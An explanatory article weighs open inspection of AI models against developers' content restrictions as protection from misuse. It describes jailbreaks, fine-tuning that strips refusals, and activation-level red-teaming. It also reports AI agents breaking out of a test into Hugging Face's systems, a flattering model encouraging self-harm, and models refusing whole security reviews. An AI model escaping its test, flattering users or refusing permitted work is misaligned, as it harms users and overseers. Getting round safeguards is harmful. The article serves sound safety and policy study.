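# Open inspection of AI systems or content restriction by developers: which protects better against misuse

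## What inspection and content restriction are

Open inspection and content restriction are two ways to protect people against the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). In open inspection, people independent of the company that built an AI system examine its internals or behaviour. Content restriction is any measure that company, the developer, uses to stop the system from producing certain outputs for certain users. Many developers combine the two. People disagree about which protects better, how much outsiders should see, and how much a developer should control.

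### Misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. It excludes accidents, such as a chatbot's wrong answer to a medical question, and damage a system does that nobody asked for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, makes the same distinction between "malicious use" and malfunctions.

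A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, for example to steal or destroy information. Language models can help with this because they write computer code. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, believes elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Such a report can only cover what the company noticed on its own service.

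Biological weapons are germs or toxins that someone releases on purpose to cause disease or death. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases of advanced biological research and banned the accounts involved. In one case, as Ortutay relates, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways related to how it spreads and evades the immune system. The people in these cases were researchers, and their work had possible peaceful uses. That is typical of biology, where a vaccine developer and a weapon maker may ask much the same thing. Every developer that restricts content has to accept some false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

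Sexual abuse imagery of children differs from both because the output itself is harmful, even if nobody acts on it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds such material online and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose most steeply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 by the foundation's count, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

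### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation that turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with a fixed set of other numbers, called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights in total. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program converts these scores into probabilities, written p(next token | text; *w*), where *w* stands for all the weights. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

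A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its intermediate results, called activations, change with every text. Activations are the closest thing to a record of what happens inside the model between question and answer.

A program sets a model's weights during training. It compares the model's predictions with real text and computes the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a finished model with a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can teach the model legal drafting or a minority language, and it can also teach the model to decline harmful requests or to stop declining them.

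Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most of their developers keep the training data and training code private.

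### The steps of access

Open and closed are the ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels at which a developer can make a system available, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between the two extremes a "false dichotomy". People who examine models call access black-box if it shows only inputs and outputs, white-box if it also shows weights, activations and gradients, and grey-box if it is anything in between. Combined, the two scales give roughly six steps.

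At the lowest level of access, an examiner sends requests to the model and studies the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit, since it at least yields evidence about the actual system. But an examiner can try only a small fraction of all possible requests, and cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Developers can ease the second problem by switching the filters off for examiners or by giving them access to a version of the model that never went through refusal training.

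At the next level of access, an examiner can see how likely the model was to pick each possible fragment of text, while an ordinary user sees only the fragment it picked. If a model would give a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a few hundred test questions will probably miss it, but the probabilities can reveal it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sharing these probabilities also carries a risk for the developer, because an outsider can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

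Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an interface. The customer supplies examples, and the developer runs the training on its own machines and keeps the weights. Fine-tuning can help examiners find abilities hidden by the model's refusals, but it also lets malicious customers weaken those refusals.

At the fourth step, the examiner reads activations and gradients while the model runs. The examiner can use gradients to search for weaknesses by calculation, while a black-box examiner has to guess. Activations can show whether the model has knowledge that its answers do not reveal. None of this requires a copy of the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) coined the term "de facto white-box" access for letting examiners run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model.

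The next form of access is possession of the weights, which allows everything above without anyone's permission but still requires hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, though small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer.

The training data come last, because weights let a person run a system, while data and code bring that person closer to rebuilding it from scratch. This order is a little misleading, since access to the data doesn't depend on access to the weights. People who have an open-weight model's weights usually haven't seen its data, and a developer can show an auditor the data but withhold the weights. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues therefore treats data, code, documentation and internal test results as a separate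 kind of access, called "outside-the-box".

The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not settled either. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an examiner's own data as grey-box access, whereas the 2024 paper reserves fine-tuning for the white-box levels. The term "grey-box access" therefore means little unless one knows what outsiders could do with the model.

### The layers of restriction

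A developer can restrict content at six points, beginning before the model exists.

Developers can first restrict content when they select training data. If they remove texts on dangerous subjects, such as enhancing viruses, the model can reveal less about them. This is difficult because filters make mistakes across trillions of words in many languages, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who reads it and why.

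After the main training, developers use refusal training, fine-tuning the model on examples and human ratings that favour declining harmful requests. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that assess each request before it reaches the main model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and block what they rate as harmful. Some developers add activation monitors, small detectors that read the main model's activations for the same purpose.

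The remaining layers concern the user more than the text. Developers monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would show, and ban offenders. They can also check identities and give verified users abilities that the public does not get, an arrangement called trusted access. A usage policy sets out what is forbidden and gives the developer grounds for a ban.

Developers combine these safeguards because each one sometimes fails. If three safeguards each missed one harmful request in ten, and their failures were independent, one request in a thousand would pass all three. Failures are rarely independent when a determined person is looking for a request that gets past every safeguard, so the true figure will be higher. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made progress against such attempts but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

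All six layers work only while the developer keeps the weights. Once people can download them, the layers fare very differently:

- Data selection survives, since there is nothing to switch off. A determined user can still teach the model what it missed, but has to find the material and do the training.
- Refusal training travels with the weights, but further training can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that even fine-tuning methods meant to resist such removal give way within minutes.
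- Classifiers survive only if the user wants them. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model may well keep them running; a criminal will not.
- Account monitoring, bans and identity checks disappear, because there is no account.
- The usage policy remains as a text, often in the licence, without anyone who can see whether users obey it.

A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. Data selection does best by this measure, and the institute's researchers rate it among the most important techniques for open-weight models.

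Once people have downloaded a model, the developer also can't correct mistakes in their copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases of 2025. OpenAI reverted an update of the closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working. A developer would likewise be unable to correct stolen copies of a closed model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

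### Inspection without release

A developer therefore decides who may examine a model and what the model may produce. The table shows the main combinations of these two choices.

| Model | Who can examine it | What restricts its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, no invited examiners | The developer; outsiders can only test the public product | All six layers |
| Closed, with invited examiners | The developer, and outsiders at whichever step it grants them | All six layers, for the public |
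| Open-weight, released with safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | Data selection, and refusal training until someone removes it |
| Open-weight, without safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | Only the law and the licence |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs in the second row. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, both tested it for Anthropic, and the public gained no extra access as a result. Inspections by invitation may not be thorough, however. Charnock and colleagues note that these two evaluators had less than a week.

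OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b started in the third row because the company built safeguards into it before release. Models move from there to the fourth row without the developer's consent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose labels in July 2026 indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Casper and colleagues (2026) report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery.

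The case for inspection therefore does not by itself justify releasing a model. Release does allow examination by people the developer did not choose, which inspection by invitation cannot. Whether that benefit justifies losing the restrictions depends partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other models and existing tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already available for download, another may add little risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each acceptable by this test, can add up to a large increase in risk.

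### What is in dispute

One of the three main questions in the debate is who finds the weaknesses. A developer knows how it built its model and sees how millions of people use it, while outsiders are more numerous, bring other skills and have less reason to want a good test result.

Open-weight and closed models also differ in who can fix a weakness once it is found. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once, but outsiders who discover a flaw depend on the developer's willingness to do so. Anyone can fix their own copy of an open-weight model, but they can't fix the copy of a user who wants to keep the flaw.

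The last question is who decides what is permitted, which better testing cannot settle. Someone has to judge whether a virologist's question is too dangerous to answer, or whether a security researcher's code is too close to an attack. The company makes that decision for a closed model, within whatever limits governments set, but in practice each person who runs an open-weight model decides for themselves.

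## The case for open inspection

People who want outsiders to examine AI systems give five main reasons, and many hold several of them. These reasons support different policies. Some support publishing a model's weights, while others support only giving examiners access or not punishing them for testing. Money also influences the debate. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

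### Tests that need a model's internals

The technical argument comes from a 2024 paper on audits by Casper and colleagues, which compares what examiners can do at each level of access. Examiners who can only question a model can prove that it fails by finding one harmful answer, but they can't prove that it won't fail on the many requests nobody tried. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

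Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights, but an examiner can use them to adjust the input instead. If L(x) measures how close input x brings the model to a harmful output, the gradient ∇L(x) gives the direction in which L rises fastest. The examiner moves x a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This works well for images because a pixel's brightness, unlike a word, can change by one percent.

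Examiners can get around that obstacle by changing the activations instead of the text. The examiner takes the activations h at some layer and searches for a change δ, no larger than a chosen limit ε, that makes the rest of the model produce a harmful answer from h + δ. If no such change exists, then no rewording that shifts those activations by less than ε can cause the failure, which is a broader claim than any list of test questions could support. In practice, a search can miss a δ that exists, and most of the evidence that this kind of robustness carries over to ordinary inputs came from image models.

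Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what else examiners can learn from activations. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern, while white-box access also allows the auditor to train a small classifier to infer the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't retaining that information and so can't tailor its answers to it. Auditors can look for dangerous knowledge in a similar way, though the methods are still imperfect.

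Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and by 2024 several research teams had found that a small number of harmful examples was enough to do this. An examiner who tries it learns what someone who stole the weights could get out of the model.

None of this requires publication. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Releasing model weights would still help research, because most academic work on evaluating AI has used models whose weights were available. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing the risks of such models, Casper called this benefit hard to overstate. Research on open models has also helped attackers. Several of the most effective attacks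 on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 grew out of work on an open one.

The main reply is that black-box tests are safer for the developer and measure what users actually encounter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes both points and considers when an audit needs more access. But for misuse, a model's usual behaviour matters less than the worst answer a determined person can extract, and access to the model's internals helps most with finding that answer. Both sides have interests in this debate. Three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, and Google argued that access to source code was unnecessary when it lobbied the European Union in 2021.

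### Results that others can repeat

A test result is of little use if nobody else can check it. If one team finds that a developer's filter misses three harmful requests in a hundred, and another finds months later that it misses one, the second team can't tell whether the first made a mistake or the developer changed something in between. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore list continual access to an unchanging model among the things researchers need in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They considered companies' reports on their own internal testing largely irreproducible, and knew of no company that had published repeatable evaluations of how well its safeguards worked.

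Outside researchers can also lose access to closed models. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to temporarily block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). An outsider studying either model at the time would have had to stop.

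Downloaded weights do not change, so a sceptic can rerun a test of the model itself a year later without asking the developer. That is a reason to release weights, but a developer could achieve much of the same benefit by keeping old versions available to researchers and announcing every change.

Defenders of closed models can reply that a frozen copy is a poor substitute for a live service because it lacks the filters and account checks, which a developer must be free to change to fix flaws quickly. There is also little evidence on how much such changes harm research. Longpre and colleagues based their list of researchers' needs on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which can't show how often a changed model has spoiled a study.

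### Who grades the safeguards

Outsiders have less reason than a developer to want a good test result, but they risk punishment for testing the developer's systems. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies' policies and found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Trying to get a forbidden output breaks the rules even if the person is a researcher who doesn't intend to use it.

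Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that the generator's images plagiarised existing work. Companies might also sue researchers under American laws on computer access and copyright. Longpre and colleagues say these risks push researchers towards less sensitive subjects and lead some to share their findings only with close contacts.

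"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks AI companies for two promises. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping its details secret for a set period, usually 90 days. With a technical safe harbour, it also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them. The paper calls it essential that the company not be the sole judge of good faith. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protections to academic research on model safety.

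Some of the same researchers later proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for testers and a centre to coordinate disclosure, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The centre matters because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) presented a working demonstration called FLARE-AI. A user fills in as few as six fields, and the system prepares a single report for every developer and public body concerned. So far it can deliver reports to only a few of them.

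Companies have been slow to set up ways to report jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both companies required confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covered even flaws it had already fixed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Anthropic has since opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement.

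Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies fear lawsuits, because a record of a reported flaw could later help prove negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has a professional interest in outside testing. HackerOne (2026), which announced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January, has a commercial interest in such testing.

Safe harbours are a smaller demand than publishing weights. Researchers would need only permission to test the product that everyone else uses and to publish what they find, not access to its internals. The usual objection is that malicious users will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour protects people based on what they did, regardless of who they claimed to be. This works for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for account bans, which have to stop an attacker in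 time.

### Tools for defenders

Attackers and defenders look for the same holes in software, so a safeguard that stops one group can stop the other. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives several reasons why defenders might gain more if everyone had capable models. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They control the software under attack and can check it before release. They may also adopt AI faster because they are already losing, whereas skilled attackers can break into almost any organisation with traditional methods. Saxe points out that AI that can help with deceptive messages has been widely available for a few years without transforming attackers' operations.

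Saxe concludes from this that developers should offer strong cyber abilities widely through closed models, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. This would broaden access but leave the weights with the developer. Saxe's case for open weights is mostly geopolitical. If American companies abandon open models, Saxe fears, democracies will end up running much of their computing on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. Saxe accepts that stronger American open models would help attackers who work out of sight, but considers dependence on China the greater danger.

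Other supporters want defenders to run the models themselves. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for this in July 2026. The safeguards on a hosted American model had hindered his company's response to an intrusion, and it had turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

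Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, drew a broader conclusion from the incident in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), arguing that openness makes AI safer. He noted that Hugging Face had been able to analyse the attack without sending sensitive logs or credentials to another company. He still wanted models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

Ng's later letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, describes a similar experience of his own. His team had asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of OpenWorker, an AI agent it had recently released. Both refused to do the whole job, so the team finished it with GLM 5.2 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Ng has a stake as well, since he promotes OpenWorker as an agent people can use with any model. Two incidents are also too few to show how often safeguards hinder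 defenders.

Many companies made the same case in an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', but conceded that open weights carry their own risks. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, and others sell cloud services or build products on them. Google and OpenAI joined although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not join.

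The most direct argument for public release is that defenders need tools they can run themselves. Trusted access could reduce refusals for security teams that had signed up beforehand, but they would still have to send their data to the developer and could lose their accounts. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, although he opposes a ban on open models.

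### Protection outside the model

The last argument is that developers are trying to stop misuse in the wrong place. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of phishing, in which an attacker emails a victim a link to a harmful page. The text of the email may be as harmless as a reminder about a deadline. The linked page makes the email malicious, and the attacker doesn't need to show that page to the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

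Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in biology, where weapon makers and ordinary researchers ask similar questions. They add that the hardest steps in making a biological weapon are in the laboratory. They therefore want most defences placed where an attacker would use the model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses to counter phishing.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written in 2026. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open models follow the best closed ones within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use the available time to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They want organisations to patch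 software faster and pay people who report flaws, schools, hospitals and power grids to get help with security testing, and suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

Advocates' main precedent for open inspection is software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. For years, such tools have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them and had an advantage over attackers in using them, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

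Keeping the weights secret achieves less if most of the protection comes from other safeguards. Brooks (2025) concludes in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Brooks previously led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Kapoor is a fellow at Mozilla, which signed the July letter.

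Narayanan and Kapoor did not think the argument justified releasing every model. They made an exception for sexual images of children, which they wanted models to refuse to produce. They also granted that account monitoring gives closed models an advantage. In 2024 they considered the marginal risk of open models low for finding software vulnerabilities but substantial for intimate images made without the subject's consent.

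Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A more serious difficulty is that defences outside the model have to be in place before attacks come. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that the US government is bad at coordinating this kind of work, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

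Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have also become less confident about cyberattacks. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admitted in September that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity. They now think AI agents could plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they call for urgent action to strengthen defenses.

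## The case for restriction by developers

Hospitals and power grids will need years to strengthen their defences, and people who favour restriction by developers argue that it is a defence already available. A company that runs a model on its own machines can see what people ask of it, refuse requests, keep records, and change the system when a refusal fails. Supporters think publishing the weights permanently gives up these controls for benefits that society could mostly get in less risky ways.

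Few advocates of restriction want every model closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an early full statement of the position, recommended in 2023 that developers hold back some highly capable models, "at least initially". Its lead author was Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The dispute is about models that could give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

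### One request through a closed service

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write a program that locks a company's files until the company pays. The request comes from an account, usually linked to an email address and often to a payment card. Before the main model processes the request, a classifier scores it for likely harm, and the service blocks it if the score is above a threshold the developer chose. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its training. If it starts to answer, a second classifier or an activation monitor can stop it partway.

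The service can log every exchange, whatever the outcome. A request for a program that encrypts files is weak evidence of misuse on its own, because makers of backup software write such programs too. It is more suspicious if the same account asked for a list of a hospital's staff the day before and asks for help with a ransom note the day after. Software can search the logs for such sequences, and for separate accounts that share a payment card or send nearly identical requests. Human investigators then review the suspicious cases and ban accounts.

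The final step protects people who had nothing to do with the case. Engineers add the request and variations on it to the classifier's training examples, check that the new version doesn't block too many legitimate requests, and install it. Every user's text passes through the developer's machines, so the new filter applies to the next person who tries the same approach. A small change like this can be made in hours, but retraining the main model takes longer. A banned user can come back under another name.

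Once the weights are downloaded, the model's own refusals are almost the only part of this sequence left, and further training can remove them. The request never leaves the user's computer, so the developer doesn't learn that a new approach works. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can rebuild most of these steps, but an attacker can pick another host or rent a machine. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, adds that many companies developing open models built in few significant safeguards to begin with.

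A developer that offers fine-tuning through an interface can also inspect the customer's examples before training on them, as Seger's paper points out, but it cannot do this when customers train their own copies of the model.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one, which favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. Developers can also lose control of a model quickly. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but a week later they were on the public internet. A model's weights usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes, so people can share them easily and without leaving a trace.

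Releasing a model also gives attackers the benefit of its training, the most expensive part of the work. The paper put the cost of training Llama 2 70B, a later Meta model, at between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs to find only one critical weakness in a power grid's software might not need to rent that hardware for long.

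This argument doesn't settle how long a developer should wait before releasing a model. Each month of delay also keeps the model from defenders who want to run it themselves, and delay achieves little once someone else has published an equally capable model.

If one developer withholds a dangerous model, another is quite likely to publish one. If ten developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10% chance of deciding that release is safe, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty developers it is about 88%. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

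People who favour restriction take this as a reason for rules that bind every developer. But without such rules, it weakens the case for restraint by a single company, which can gain only the time until a rival publishes. Closed services have a similar problem, because an attacker can choose whichever one blocks least, though a careless company can still fix its hosted model when customers or a government demand it.

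Besides catching individuals, monitoring shows the developer what attackers are trying, so engineers can defend against the methods people actually use. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that AI companies know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological misuse with closed models. This advantage may shrink, because attackers who want to avoid monitoring can move to open-weight models, where their attempts won't appear in the developer's logs.

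### Why software may be a poor guide

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, where strangers find and repair each other's mistakes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that openness usually helps defenders more than attackers in software. It draws on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, who asked whether attackers would get the information anyway, how many people would help build a defence, and how easily a solution would spread. The answers favour openness in software because attackers can often find a bug without anyone publishing it, programmers can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair.

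A flaw in a model is harder to deal with than a flaw in ordinary software. Researchers often can't tell what inside the model causes it, and a fix may make the harmful behaviour rarer without ending it. Users also have less reason to install the fix, because a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do before, whereas a software update protects the person who installs it. An attacker will keep the old version, and so may someone who simply wants an image generator to produce nude art.

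The paper calls its conclusion tentative because the balance depends on the model, its use and which parts are released. Its reasoning is also stronger for flaws in models than for flaws elsewhere, because when a defender uses an open-weight model to find a bug in ordinary software, the fix still spreads through automatic updates.

The paper found that opening models to outside scrutiny was most useful for studying complex safety problems. It proposed getting much of that benefit in other ways, such as giving independently chosen auditors privileged access and paying members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. It also conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin, and its case for restriction concerned the models that would follow.

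### The position in 2026

By 2026, leading developers and government institutes had come to treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October, starts from that concern. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a failure before it happens and look for its causes. The paper examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about the first such attack, which the paper describes as falsifiable. Distributors matter especially for open-weight models because a hosting site is often the last party able to stop a download. Casper also led the 2024 paper that called for white-box audits, so a researcher can worry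 about how models reach attackers and still want deep inspection. Pazzanese (2026), in the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, summarised the message as a warning that firms must act now.

Juelich, another of the paper's authors, has reported evidence that closed services also fail. According to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Juelich that they had begun using AI years earlier. A defender of restriction can reply that each company can correct its model for everyone after such a test. That helps only if the companies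 make the corrections, and in this case it took outside investigators to make the failures public.

The UK AI Security Institute takes a milder position, describing open-weight systems as the "lifeblood" of open research while warning that they can spread harmful abilities "rapidly and irreversibly". It considers withholding the weights a strong defence for high-risk systems. If a dangerous model has already been released, the institute suggests halting downloads and replacing the model with a safer version so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. That should work with ordinary users, who want the newest model, but criminals will keep whichever version is more useful to them.

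Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, applied the argument to cyberattacks in *The Defender's Window* in mid-August 2026. He explained that OpenAI had begun releasing its models' cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* calls this head start the "defender's window". Open-weight models were only a few months behind. Brockman tested defensive use on his own website, where a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

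Brockman also warned that an open-weight model due at the end of August would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Some evidence suggests that such alarm is premature. In July, American and British government testers had tried Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

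After OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, Brockman wrote in his post that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. The admission is awkward for his side of the debate because a developer can only restrict an ability that it knows its model has. The Next Web noted in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July and moved the work to other teams.

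Amodei worries most about biology. In the July statement he suggested that sufficiently capable models might let attackers quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compared the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not address the danger, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He would use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He adds that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

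Two later essays put more of the burden on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The first of his three steps would give teams of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each leading company. Anthropic committed to this step and had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. There he argued that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Amodei thus favours close inspection of developers by evaluators inside the company, which doesn't require a public release of the weights.

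### Secrecy and control

Critics call this approach security through obscurity, or protecting a system by hiding how it works. Security engineers have long distrusted it because the protection fails once someone discovers the design. A well-designed cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

Defenders of restriction answer that they rely on controlling the model, which doesn't require keeping its design secret. A bank can publish how it checks for fraud without letting customers switch the checks off. Similarly, a developer can describe its classifiers, report how often they fail and invite outsiders to attack them while keeping the model on its own machines. As part of his strategy in the November essay, Amodei wants companies to publish their safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them.

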